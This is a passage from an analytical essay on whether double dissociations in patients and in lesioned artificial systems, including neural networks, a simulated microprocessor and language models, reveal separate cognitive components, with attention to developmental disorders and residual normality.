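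Ashby also suspects that the method lacks the statistical power to detect a second variable. Dunn and colleagues answer that it detected one in their own experiments on how people learn categories. That result shows that the method can detect a second variable, but not how often it misses one, and they acknowledge that its power is an open question. Even when the points fit one curve, the experiment may have happened to change two variables in step.

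The method has nevertheless overturned some results. In one study, doing a memory task at the same time made it harder to learn categories defined by a rule, but had little effect on learning categories without one. This looked like evidence for two learning systems. When Newell, Dunn and Kalish examined the same kind of dissociation and left out the participants who had learned nothing, a single variable could explain the results. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, by Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), is named for such reversals. Many well-known dissociations vanish without the assumption that scores change in direct proportion to the variable behind them.

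Researchers have begun to apply the method to social abilities. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* uses it to compare working out what other people think with working out what they feel. As the title indicates, the evidence favours more than one underlying dimension. This supports a distinction better than a pair of t-tests would, but it concerns understanding other people's feelings, not the motivation to do anything about them.

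Ashby still gives some weight to ordinary dissociations, in which something affects one task but not the other. He argues that if researchers found ten of them, a theory with several systems had predicted all ten in advance, and no single-system theory could explain them, together they should count as strong support for the theory. Dunn and colleagues reply that an ordinary dissociation has no evidential value because it lies on the boundary between results that one variable can produce and results that require two. In their view, even a hundred such results provide no evidence if each is consistent with one variable.

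Ashby has the stronger argument here, because a result that a rival theory merely permits can still favour the theory that predicted it. But his argument only works if someone made the prediction beforehand, and few accounts of social drives are precise enough to yield one.

### Proof or best explanation

Some critics reject the whole practice of inferring separate components from dissociations. Van Orden, Pennington and Stone, in *What do double dissociations prove?*, argue that researchers assume the modules they claim to find. Researchers look for a "pure" case of a deficit, but they need a theory of the modules to decide which cases are pure. When a case turns out to have other problems, they tighten the criteria or divide the module again, and they can continue doing either indefinitely. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why double dissociations don't mean much*, report apparent double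 dissociations in a simulated network with only one route, which they attribute to the tails of an ordinary bell curve.

Davies defends the argument against papers like these by saying that it is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. He observes that reaction times prove nothing by themselves either, yet nobody writes a paper called "Reaction times don't mean much". Coltheart takes the same view of the argument, and the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz had remarked on its "logical insufficiency" as early as 1968.

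Davies is right about what the argument can be at its best, but some researchers have made the claim that its critics attack. Teuber had written of "conclusive proof", and Shallice complained in 1988 that his colleagues had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate subsystems as if they followed almost by logic. In a passage that Ganis and Chater quote, Shallice also stated that the inference would be valid only if one also assumed that damage to non-modular systems does not produce double dissociations.

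If the argument is about the best explanation, it matters how much better one explanation is than another. Davies works through an example that compares a theory in which one system performs both tasks with a theory in which each task has its own route. He supposes that if there is only one system, two patients from a clinic have a 0.001 chance of forming a double dissociation.

For the two-route theory, he allows an even chance that both routes are spread over the whole brain, in which case the probability is again 0.001. Otherwise each route has its own location. The probability is then 0.1 if the two patients have damage in different places and zero if they have it in the same place, and these are equally likely. The overall probability is

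½ × 0.001 + ½ × (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0) = 0.0255.

This is 25.5 times the probability under the one-system theory, so the evidence from the patients multiplies the odds in favour of two routes by 25.5. If scans show that the damage is in different places, the probability rises to 0.0505 and the factor to 50.5. Meeting Teuber's abandoned condition therefore nearly doubles the strength of the evidence, provided that the routes are usually in the same places in different people.

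Coltheart has argued that brain scans cannot help decide between theories of this kind, because a theory about the parts of the mind makes no prediction about where they are. Davies answers that such a theory makes no prediction about patients either without an assumption about how likely damage is to affect only one part. Researchers who accept that assumption have no good reason to rule out evidence about location.

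The numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If a single system produced double dissociations in 1% of pairs instead of 0.1%, the factor of 25.5 would fall to 3. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the two patients for their scores. Among 500 patients there are 124,750 possible pairs, so even at the 0.1% rate a single system would yield about 125 double dissociations that a researcher could select. Juola and Plunkett's point about the tails of the curve is strongest when pairs are selected this way.

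Shallice's more practical reply to the sceptics is that conclusions from patients agree with those from healthy people in the areas where researchers have studied both closely, including short-term memory, reading and visual perception. This agreement would be surprising if artefacts were common. It is a good argument for those areas, but it doesn't extend to social motivation until someone has shown a similar agreement there.

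Despite his doubts, Chater accepts that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence when a whole class of models cannot reproduce it. For example, some patients read familiar words fairly well but cannot read invented ones, and this has been a serious difficulty for certain network models of reading. The evidence is strong because the models are explicit enough to be tested against it.

For the same reason, how strongly a double dissociation supports separate components depends on the alternative theory. Davies's alternative is a single system, which would rarely produce patients with opposite impairments. Two shared components such as m₁ and m₂ would produce such patients about as readily as two dedicated ones, so these patients would hardly favour either theory. A patient who had completely lost one ability but scored normally on the other would be stronger evidence. In the worked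 example, destroying m₁ completely would lower the task II score to 0.8, so a normal score on task II would count against that arrangement.

If someone lost all sympathy but kept a fully normal sense of guilt, the most natural conclusion would be that sympathy needs something that guilt needs little or none of. That might be a drive, or it might be one small step in a process that sympathy and guilt otherwise share, like the chemical step that differs between how the body handles prawns and how it handles peanuts.

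## Double dissociations in systems whose design is known

A neuropsychologist who infers two components from two patients can't check the inference against a known design of the brain. With an artificial system, a researcher can damage it, infer its components from its failures in the same way, and compare the result with the actual design. Chater and Ganis tried this with a simple electrical system and concluded that even when a system has modules, double dissociations typically will not reveal what they are.

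### Three games on one processor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) did the same on a much larger scale in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles, whose circuits engineers understand completely. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still run each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

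Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two games. Some of these removals stopped Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and others did the reverse. By the usual reasoning from double dissociations, the chip would contain some transistors specific to Donkey Kong and others specific to Space Invaders.

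The processor contains no component specific to Donkey Kong or any other game. Games differ in their programs, which are stored outside the processor. Each transistor belongs to a circuit with a simple, general job, such as adding binary digits, and any program may use that circuit. A fault in the circuit can stop one game but not another because their instructions use it in different ways.

Losing one transistor is unlike having a stroke, and brains tolerate the loss of single cells far better than chips tolerate the loss of single transistors, so we can't use the study to estimate how often the inference fails in patients. Tests of addition and storage would probably have led Jonas and Kording closer to the real circuits, but choosing those tests requires already knowing what the chip does. Donkey Kong is a natural unit for the player but not for the hardware, and sympathy, which is a natural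 unit for people who describe each other's behaviour, might not be one for the brain either.

### Plaut's reading network

An artificial neural network is a closer comparison to the brain, because nobody designs a brain circuit by circuit. The network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until each input leads to the right output. The programmer chooses the layout, but the division of labour within the network emerges from training.

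In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut tested the inference on such a network by trying to explain two opposite patterns seen in real patients. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, may read "forest" as "tree", and they usually find concrete words easier than abstract ones. A patient known as PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. KF, whose short-term memory loss had surprised Shallice, also had deep dyslexia and scored 73% and 14%. Another patient, CAV, showed the opposite pattern, reading 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. The traditional explanation is that the two kinds of word have separate modules.

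Plaut and Shallice had described the network two years earlier. They trained it on 20 pairs of words, each made up of a concrete and an abstract word that differ by one letter, such as TART and TACT. The letters activate ten intermediate units, which in turn activate units for 98 features of meaning, such as being brown or having to do with money. Ten "clean-up" units receive signals from the meaning units and send signals back, which pushes a rough pattern towards the exact meaning of a word the network has learned. A second part of the network then turns meaning into speech sounds. Concrete words have 18.2 features on average and abstract words 4.7, but neither kind has its own pathway.

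Plaut and Shallice then removed random connections from one pathway at a time, repeating each lesion 50 times. The table gives average scores for three of these lesions.

| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 50% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 43.5% | 56.4% |
| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

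The first two rows form a crossover, so damage to a single resource cannot explain them. But the network has no module for either kind of word. A concrete word has many features, which drive the clean-up units strongly, while an abstract word has few and leaves them close to neutral. When the pathway from letters is damaged, clean-up can therefore correct errors on many concrete words but fewer abstract ones. Losing most of the clean-up pathway removes support that the network relied on to read concrete words, but it can still read many abstract words without that support. Lighter damage to the clean-up pathway did not reliably affect one kind of word more than the other.

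As in the arrangement with m₁ and m₂, both tasks use both parts to different degrees, but here this arose through training. This case also satisfies Teuber's condition because the two lesions are in different places. Their locations show that the two places do different work, but not that one handles concrete words and the other abstract ones.

The table gives only averages, so it omits a second result. As Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) recount in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Plaut found that random damage to either pathway could produce either pattern. Damage between letters and intermediate units mostly hurt abstract words, and damage to the clean-up pathway mostly hurt concrete ones, but both had exceptions. Two simulated patients with damage in the same pathway could show opposite patterns just because they had lost different connections.

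Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had no intermediate or clean-up units. Letters connected directly to meaning, and the meaning units connected to one another. The researchers trained ten versions, copied each ten times, and removed 10% to 80% of one kind of connection. Damage between letters and meaning usually hurt performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage among the meaning units almost always hurt performance on concrete words more. The researchers therefore reproduced Plaut's second result for only one pathway.

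Even that result depends on a generous definition. Malharin and colleagues counted a copy as evidence of a selective deficit if its error was larger for one kind of word, without testing whether the gap was unusual. Juola and Plunkett would expect gaps of ordinary size in both directions from the two tails of a bell curve. The error measure also treats the two kinds of word differently. It is the distance between the pattern of features the network produces and the correct pattern. If damage silenced every feature, a word with 18 features would have an error of √18, or 4.2, and a word with 5 an error of √5, or 2.2, although the network had lost both words completely.

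### The effect of scale

Before Plaut's paper, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) had asked in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* whether results like these depend on network size. They trained a small network to copy eight binary digits, but to flip the last three whenever the first four were all 0 or all 1. This gave 224 patterns that followed the rule and 32 exceptions. The network had 16 hidden units, which lie between input and output. Removing one caused errors on 0.9% of the rule patterns and 50% of the exceptions, while removing another caused errors on 50% of the rule patterns and 25% of the exceptions. Cutting a single connection could cause errors on 41.5% of the rule patterns and none of the exceptions.

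A few units and connections in the network had so much influence that losing one was bound to disrupt some of its responses, and Bullinaria and Chater did not conclude that it had separate modules for rules and exceptions. They also found dissociations in networks with completely random weights, which had learned nothing. In 10,000 trials, 85 showed a gap between rule patterns and exceptions so large that a standard statistical test would predict only one such case. This is probably because the test treats errors as independent, whereas one bad weight produces many related errors. With a different task, they found fewer dissociations than the test predicted.

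In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria reports that apparent double dissociations disappear as networks grow and each unit contributes less to any one output. Only a single dissociation remains, because regular items survive more damage than irregular ones. In a network with 30 hidden units, one unit's contribution was often larger than the total signal reaching an output unit, since the other contributions partly cancelled out, so removing that unit could reverse the answer. This rarely happened with 100 hidden units. Bullinaria estimates that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before researchers can trust its dissociations.

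Bullinaria accepts that Plaut's lesions at two sites produced opposite effects. The two pathways contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so damaging them unsurprisingly has different effects. The only disagreement is over whether to call the pathways modules, a word Bullinaria would prefer researchers to avoid altogether.

That reply covers lesions in two pathways, but not opposite deficits from damage to a single pathway. The networks' small scale is a good explanation for those deficits. Plaut's intermediate and clean-up layers had only ten units each. In Malharin and colleagues' network, a word activates at most four letter units, so each meaning unit receives letter signals through at most four active connections, and losing one has a large effect. The meaning units have many more connections with one another, and damage to those connections produced almost no opposite deficits.

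Even a large network can produce a crossover without separate modules. Bullinaria trained one on irregular items about 30 times as often as on regular ones, to offset their difficulty. Removing different numbers of units or connections then produced the crossover. This required careful balancing, but a similar balance may arise naturally in languages, because irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often.

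Random damage to a large network can also hide the fact that two modules are separate. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units, including a module of 100 for long multiplication and another of 100 for long division. If someone removes 40 units at random, the chance of sparing the division module completely is about five in a million, so both skills will nearly always suffer. Strokes are more informative than random damage only if anatomical modularity holds, meaning that cells with similar functions lie close together.

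Even a clean dissociation may give the wrong idea of what a part does. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, removed single units from small networks after working out what each unit responded to. A network that judged logical arguments made 96 errors on each of two kinds of "if … then" argument without its fifth hidden unit, and none on the other kinds. Without its sixth, it made 192 errors on "not both … and" arguments and none on the rest. The fifth unit also responded to "not both … and" arguments, but removing it caused no errors on them, presumably because the sixth unit could handle them alone. Anyone who saw only the scores would therefore call the fifth an "if … then" unit. Medler and colleagues conclude that a double dissociation does require some specialisation inside a network, but that behaviour alone would have misled them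 about what the specialised units did.

### Modules spread across many units

All these studies looked for components in particular places by removing transistors, units or connections. A network may also keep two functions separate even if neither has units of its own. Suppose one function uses a signal a and another uses a signal b. If the first unit's activity is a + b and the second's is a − b, removing either unit disturbs both functions. But half the sum of the two activities is a, and half their difference is b. Someone who knew this could subtract a from both units and leave b untouched.

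Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this idea into three levels of modularity.

- Unit modularity means that the two functions occupy different units.
- Orthogonal modularity means that a rotation of the activity separates them, as in the example. Each function then has its own subspace, a set of directions in the space of all possible patterns of activity.
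- Linear modularity allows subspaces that are not at right angles to each other. The researchers limit how much the transformation may stretch the activity.

Each level includes the one before it. An optimisation procedure finds the subspaces by adjusting the transformation until each subspace contains enough information for one of the two tasks. The researchers then test the result by ablation, which means removing or silencing part of an artificial system. At every time step, they transform the activity, set one subspace to zero, transform back and let the network continue. Their double dissociation index is higher when ablating each subspace harms that subspace's task, and lower when it also harms the other task.

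They applied this to networks that had learned 11 simple laboratory tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The results depended on the formula that turns a unit's input into its output. In networks with the softplus formula, 74% of the units specialised in one of these two tasks, and removing specialised units gave an index of 0.59. In networks with the tanh formula, only 30% specialised, and the index for removing units was 0.00. Searching for a better choice of units raised it only to 0.08, but it reached 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a linear transformation. Earlier researchers had concluded from single units that tanh networks had no modular structure.

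The index probably understates how separable the functions are. In the softplus networks it was 0.73 after rotation and 0.70 after a general linear transformation. Every rotation is a linear transformation, so the wider search could have reached at least 0.73. But the two tasks were easy to separate because they share no computational requirements. Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for content and style in vision models, and for grammar and meaning in language models. They assessed these mainly by checking whether similar items lay close together in the relevant subspace, which is weaker evidence than impairing one task while sparing another.

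Whether a subspace counts as a component depends on its intended use. It meets a modest definition because it can make a partly independent contribution and a researcher can switch it off separately. This could be useful for removing a skill from a trained network, although the separation was less clean in the tanh networks than in the softplus ones.

Engineers usually expect to be able to specify a component in advance, build it separately and install it in another machine. Saha and colleagues found their subspaces only after training, with a search set up to separate two chosen tasks. A search with a different pair of tasks might divide the same activity differently. Testing on new data, as they did, guards against a division that worked by luck, but it does not show that the network has one natural set of parts. A designer who learned that sympathy had its own subspace in a trained network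 would know how to suppress it in that network, but not what to write to produce it.

Studies of patients are unlikely to reveal such subspaces. A stroke destroys cells in a particular place, so it cannot remove one direction of activity from millions of cells and leave the other directions intact. If sympathy were separate only in this sense, brain damage would disturb it along with everything else the same cells did, and clinicians might never find a selective loss.

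### Compensation after ablation

A damaged system keeps running, so a test measures what the remaining parts can do together. Plaut and Shallice saw this in another reading network, in which signals travelled in both directions. When they damaged the connections that cleaned up its speech sounds, signals from the meaning units partly compensated, without further training.

Bullinaria and Chater found that relearning after damage could create, remove or reverse a dissociation in small networks. Networks with plenty of spare units recovered completely, leaving no dissociation. Many patients improve quickly after a brain injury, so their pattern of deficits may depend on when they are tested. Faults that exist before training raise further problems, as McClelland and Lupyan argue for developmental disorders in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*.

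Compensation also occurs in language models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified a few attention heads, parts that move information between positions in a text, which copied "Mary" to the end. When they removed these heads, other heads that had contributed little took over, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%.

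In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed a whole attention layer from a language model and found that a later layer made up for part of the loss. They named the effect after the mythical beast that regrows its heads. It appeared even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly silences parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups.

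Some of this apparent repair has a simpler cause. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head that weakens the prediction of a word when earlier parts of the model have copied it too confidently. If a researcher removes those earlier parts, the head has less to suppress, so it suppresses less and the loss looks smaller. This accounted for 39% of the compensation in one narrow task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found compensation on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete, sometimes excessive, and varied widely between prompts.

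These results do not contradict subtractivity, since ablation adds no new component. But subtractivity assumes only that damage removes parts. It doesn't imply that a patient's score equals the normal score minus what the missing part contributed, because the remaining parts may behave differently after the damage. Good performance after a lesion therefore doesn't show that the lost part contributed nothing before. In a network, a researcher can measure a part's contribution before removing it, and can then also remove the parts suspected of compensating for it, but a clinician can't do either with a patient.

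### Language models and patients with aphasia

Some researchers use an artificial system in the opposite way, starting with one known to lack a certain part and asking which of its failures resemble those of patients. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, did this for picture naming with LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes in images and produces text. According to an influential theory, people first select a word and then assemble its sounds. Earlier computer models supported the theory, but their programmers had built both stages into them. LLaVA has no stage for assembling speech sounds, and nobody designed it to test theories of naming.

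Yang and colleagues added random noise to LLaVA's weights until it began to misname pictures. They compared its errors with those of 88 people who had aphasia, a loss of language, after a stroke. For each of eight kinds of response, they tested whether the same pictures from a set of 175 tended to produce it in both the model and the patients.

Before looking at the patient data, they predicted that the model and patients would agree about which pictures people name correctly and about three kinds of error that arise in selecting a word, such as saying "dog" for "cat". They predicted disagreement on errors that depend on sound, such as "mat" for "cat", and on invented words unlike the right one. They made no prediction about failures to respond or invented words that resemble the right one.

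The six correlations for the predicted matches and the open categories ranged from 0.32 to 0.50. The correlations for the two predicted mismatches were 0.11 and 0.08, neither statistically significant. Because the researchers predicted this pattern, it is stronger evidence for two stages than a dissociation explained afterwards.

The six matches and two mismatches are less clear-cut than they appear. The theory assigns invented words that resemble the target to the sound stage, yet a model without that stage matched the patients on them. Yang and colleagues had suggested that such errors might also arise in word selection, but if so, the match does little to test the boundary between the stages. With 175 pictures, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with true values from slightly below zero to about 0.25, so there may be some weak agreement. Patients' error rates may also be less stable for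 some categories than for others, which would lower the correlations for those categories. The reported reliability above 0.998 is for repeated runs of the model, not for the patients' error rates.

LLaVA also cannot hear, has no mouth to control and did not learn to speak as children do. Any of these might explain why its errors differ from patients' errors when sound is involved. To attribute the difference to the missing stage that assembles speech sounds, researchers would need a second model that has this stage but otherwise resembles LLaVA. They would then have to show that its errors match the patients' in the two categories where LLaVA's do not.

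## From an atypically developed brain to the typical one

Arguments from Williams syndrome, and usually from psychopathy too, depend on residual normality, the assumption that everything except the missing part developed as usual. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002) named this assumption in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?* and complained that most researchers who rely on it have never argued for it.

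On a standard account, skilled readers have one route that sounds out letters and another that recognises whole words. After brain damage, some adults can still read familiar words but not invented ones, which suggests that they have lost the sounding-out route. Some children who struggle to learn to read show the same pattern. The psychologist Christine Temple has remarked that a neuropsychologist who saw only the test data for such disorders could not tell the adults from the children. However, the children may differ from typical readers by more than a missing sounding-out route. A child who cannot sound out words has had to learn every word in some other way, so the whole-word route may have developed into something that no typical reader has.

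The assumption of residual normality also affects which data researchers collect. A researcher who holds it may accept a normal score as proof of a normal process and stop testing.

### Damage before and after learning

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith tested the idea on a neural network that learned to form the past tense of verbs. Its 500 invented verbs were modelled on English. Of these, 410 were regular and added an ending like "-ed", and 90 were exceptions, most of which changed a vowel, as "hide" becomes "hid". The undamaged network learned all 500 and applied the regular rule correctly to 77% of new verbs.

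The researchers damaged some networks after training, to imitate an injury in adulthood, and others before training, to imitate a developmental disorder. They used three kinds of damage.

| Kind of damage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing connections | Losing 80% cuts regular verbs to about 90% correct | Losing 2.5% has the same effect |
| Adding random noise to the hidden units | At a standard deviation of 0.2, the network learns nothing | At 0.7, it still gets some verbs right |
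| Making units respond more sharply | Little effect | Exceptions fall from 100% to 30% correct |

Losing connections harms a trained network more than an untrained one, because the trained network's connections already hold knowledge. The untrained network loses only some of its capacity to learn, and it has plenty to spare. Noise does more harm when it is present during learning, because trained units can absorb a good deal of it, while a network that learns amid noise never gets a reliable version of what it has to learn.

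The third kind of damage changes the formula for a unit's activity, 1/(1 + e^(−x/T)), where x is the unit's total input and T controls how gradual the response is. With an input of 1, lowering T from 1 to 0.25 raises the activity from 0.73 to 0.98. A network trained with a low T can adjust its connections to suit it. If T is lowered only after training, the connections no longer fit, and performance drops most on the exceptions.

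Early damage impaired exception verbs more than late damage did, even when the two impaired regular verbs about equally. With noise throughout training, one set of networks got 90% of regular verbs and 69% of exceptions right. With more noise added after training, the figures were 87% and 79%. The same was true when the damage consisted of removing connections. The regular verbs, which are numerous and similar, had used most of the network's limited capacity during learning. However, milder early losses of connections improved the network's handling of new verbs.

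When McClelland and Lupyan repeated the experiment with 80% of connections missing from the start, their network got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions right. The 75% is well below the original 90%, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They then imitated a hearing problem in an intact network by deleting the regular ending from 60% of the examples it learned from. This network got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of exceptions right. The two networks show opposite patterns, although neither has a separate part for either kind of verb. McClelland and Lupyan do not offer this as a realistic model of any child, and they expect a real hearing problem would affect some exceptions too. But the result is a reason for caution about claims such as Steven Pinker's that Williams syndrome and a language disorder form a "genetic double dissociation" in past-tense grammar.

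In a commentary published with Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's article, Susan Levine and colleagues point out that the networks damaged late had no chance to relearn, whereas patients do. Part of the difference between early and late damage in the table therefore comes from letting only the networks damaged early adapt.

An engineer who omits a reward term normally does so before training. In this respect, an agent trained without a reward for sympathy is more like a person who never developed sympathy than one who lost it. Developmental cases may therefore be a better guide than cases of later loss to what such an agent would become. However, they are less useful for identifying the parts of a typical mind, because everything the person learned afterwards may have adjusted to the lack of sympathy.

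### Two routes that share the work

The first network had no separate parts that could fail alone, so Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith built another with two routes from input to output, a direct one and an indirect one that passed through 20 hidden units. They did not assign regular or irregular verbs to either route. The direct route learns quickly but has trouble with irregular verbs, while the indirect route learns more slowly but can handle them.

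To find out what each route did, the researchers removed half of one route's connections after training and compared the effect with the same damage to the other route. Regular verbs had come to depend more on the direct route and exceptions more on the indirect one, though both routes contributed to both kinds of verb.

Then the researchers damaged one route before training. The other route took over part of the damaged route's work, and performance suffered on every kind of verb. If residual normality held, the other route would have developed as usual and done only its usual work. When the researchers removed half of a route's connections at the end, performance also fell more in networks with early damage than in networks without it, even if the early-damaged networks had been performing reasonably well. Testing people under strain might reveal compensation in a similar way.

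For comparison, the researchers trained a version in which the direct route was trained only on regular verbs and the indirect route only on exceptions. Residual normality did hold in this version, because neither route could learn the other's verbs. After early damage to the indirect route, both versions could produce nearly the same scores, with regular verbs close to perfect and exceptions badly impaired. The near-perfect score on regular verbs came from a normal direct route in the version with assigned verbs, but from two atypically developed routes in the original version. A psychologist who saw only the scores could not have told the two versions apart. The problem was much smaller after late damage, because the routes had already formed.

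Levine and colleagues showed with a little algebra that the original version could hardly have behaved otherwise. During training, each connection to an output unit changes in proportion to

(d − a)s,

where d is the correct activity of the output unit, a is its actual activity and s is the activity of the unit at the other end of the connection. Both routes contribute to a. Suppose the correct activity is 1. If two healthy routes together produce 0.9, the error is 0.1. If damage to the indirect route lowers the total to 0.6, the error is 0.4, and every active connection in the undamaged direct route changes four times as much. Damage to either route therefore alters what the other one learns.

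The simulation thus illustrates a property of its learning rule and is evidence about people only if brains learn in a similar way. Richard Cooper, another commentator, objects that both simulations used the same rule, which most researchers consider biologically implausible, and that real brains may compensate more or less than these networks do. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith answer that brains probably do learn from their errors in some way. They also considered four competing models of the past tense and judged that no model they had examined would show residual normality. They accept that the simulations do not disprove the assumption for people.

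### Conditions for residual normality

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith describe five features that could help the rest of a learning system to develop normally after early damage.

- Each part can do only its own kind of work. In one model of how infants reach for objects, one channel identifies an object and another tracks its position. Neither has the right machinery to replace the other.
- The parts compete strongly, so that whichever is best at a task claims it and prevents the others from learning it. The same part would also have to win in typical and atypical development.
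- The parts commit to their tasks early and irreversibly, before the disorder takes effect.
- Something sorts the material and sends each part only what it should learn, as the researchers did with the verbs. A theory of this kind has to explain where the sorting comes from.
- The parts have too little spare capacity to take on extra work. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith think this may be necessary but is not enough by itself.

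These conditions are hard to meet. In the reaching model, small variations in what the identity channel picks up across the visual field could in principle reveal an object's position. Coltheart and colleagues tried to write a reading program that would learn only the regular pronunciations of letters, but it still learned 5 of 47 exception words. One explanation of a developmental language disorder is that children have lost the mechanism for regular verbs and rely on memory. For this to be right, their memory must be large enough for a couple of hundred exceptions but too small for the couple of thousand common regular verbs, since storing those would hide the problem. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith note that nobody had offered evidence for such a limit.

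Residual normality would also follow if the brain's modules were innate and developed independently of each other. The authors doubt this for the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, but they think residual normality is more plausible across broad divisions, such as between the cortex and the structures beneath it. This helps Byrnes's account, which places the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If those structures learn little, one drive could be weak from birth while the others remained normal. But the cortex would still have learned from an unusual set of rewards, and an adult's behaviour depends on that learning as well as on the drives.

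Later simulations in Thomas and Richardson's *Atypical representational change* varied the conditions under which the two routes develop. Raising the number of hidden units from 20 to 100 shifted most of the processing to the indirect route. Making one route learn four times as fast also changed the division of labour, because the faster route learned verbs before the slower one could. All these networks still learned the verbs, with little outward sign beyond delays or an uneven pace of learning. An atypical structure therefore need not produce a lasting deficit.

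The way the routes competed strongly affected how much they specialised. They partly specialised when they learned from a shared error, but became redundant when each learned every verb independently, with both able to do most of the task. To obtain fully separate modules, Thomas and Richardson trained each route only on its own verbs and then used the output of the route with higher confidence. The direct route so often gave wrong outputs with high confidence that they had to multiply the indirect route's confidence by 200. They conclude that a disorder that doesn't disturb competition should not disturb the modular layout either.

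Another of their simulations comes closer to what defenders of residual normality expect. A network learned to arrange concepts such as animals, fruit and tools on a map, with similar things near each other. When the researchers cut the map from 196 units to 49, living and non-living things still had separate regions, but the network became worse at distinguishing items within a category. When they changed how neighbouring units influenced each other, it could hardly distinguish such items, and with the more extreme change the separate regions disappeared too.

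Experiments on opossums had given similar results. After researchers reduced the developing cortex on one side of the brain, the areas for sight, touch and hearing kept their usual arrangement, though more cells responded to several senses. When other researchers disrupted input from the eyes early in development, touch and hearing expanded into the area that normally serves sight. The layout of a brain can thus survive some early disturbances but not others. Even when the layout survived, the disturbance did more than remove one part, because it changed how cells throughout the smaller cortex responded.

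### Replies from cognitive neuropsychology

Nancy Jackson and Max Coltheart defend using adult models by separating two kinds of cause. The proximal cause of a reading problem is whatever is wrong with the person's reading system now. Distal causes, such as a gene, an injury or poor teaching, explain how it got that way. An adult with brain damage and a child with dyslexia could have the same proximal cause despite their different histories.

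Jackson and Coltheart reject residual normality for developing systems. They expect one early deficit to have wide effects, and note that children who read exception words badly often read invented words badly too. They think an adult model can allow for this if its settings are changed, for instance by giving it fewer known words. They are also sceptical of simulated disorders, and ask what change to a learning algorithm would correspond to growing up in a home with little conversation.

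The distinction is useful for describing a particular child, but it does not let a researcher infer how the typical brain is organized. Suppose a child's sounding-out route is weak and the whole-word route has developed unusually to compensate. A neuropsychologist might discover this proximal cause without knowing the child's history, but the unusual whole-word route would still belong to this child and not to readers in general. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith add that any description of a mature system must describe one that development could have produced.

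Temple and the linguist Harald Clahsen take a stronger position. Thomas and Richardson quote them as seeing no empirical evidence that any developmental disorder involves a "fundamentally different organisation from normal", only evidence of normal components that are missing or less developed. They also thought that the two-route simulation supported residual normality, because early damage to the indirect route seemed to leave regular verbs unharmed. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith replied that removing 60% of the indirect route before training lowered performance on regular verbs from 100% to 99%, and removing 90% lowered it to 95%.

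Temple and Clahsen are right that this is a small loss. On a test with 20 regular verbs, a score of 95% means one mistake, and few clinicians would call that a deficit. But residual normality is the claim that the undamaged route develops normally, and here that route had come to handle exceptions that the other route would normally handle. A nearly normal score cannot settle whether residual normality holds.

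The psychologist Yonata Levy makes the stronger empirical point that studies of developmental disorders usually report late or uneven learning, and rarely errors that typical children never make. If these children's minds had a radically different structure, we would expect stranger mistakes. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith reply that standard tests measure only normal abilities, and they cite the calendar calculations of some autistic people as an example of a new one. Their simulations suggest a better answer. Irregular verbs are harder than regular ones for many different networks, so children with differently organised minds might make the same mistakes because they face the same task. Levy's observation still counts against the more extreme claims about atypical brains.

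Franck Ramus offers direct evidence from dyslexia for residual normality. He and his colleagues gave 16 adults with dyslexia and 16 controls a ten-hour set of tests. All 16 adults with dyslexia had trouble processing speech sounds. Ten also had problems with hearing, four with movement and two with vision, but five performed normally on every test in these three areas. Ramus regards those five as a clear case of a specific deficit in an otherwise normal system.

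This is much better evidence than a normal score on one short test. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith object that the five were adults who might have compensated for wider problems in childhood, and they would prefer to follow infants at risk of dyslexia. Their disagreement with Ramus is narrower than it looks, because he accepts that the sounding-out and whole-word routes cannot really develop independently. He defends residual normality only for abilities outside speech sounds and reading, and Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith find residual normality more plausible for such broad divisions.

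Naama Friedmann and Aviah Gvion found a more specific similarity between acquired and developmental cases. Some people read words with the letters in the wrong order, such as "bread" for "beard". When reading aloud, adults with this problem after brain damage made letter-order errors 21% of the time and replaced one letter with another only 1% of the time. For people with the problem since childhood, the figures were 15% and 1%. Such a close match is hard to explain unless both groups have trouble with the same process.

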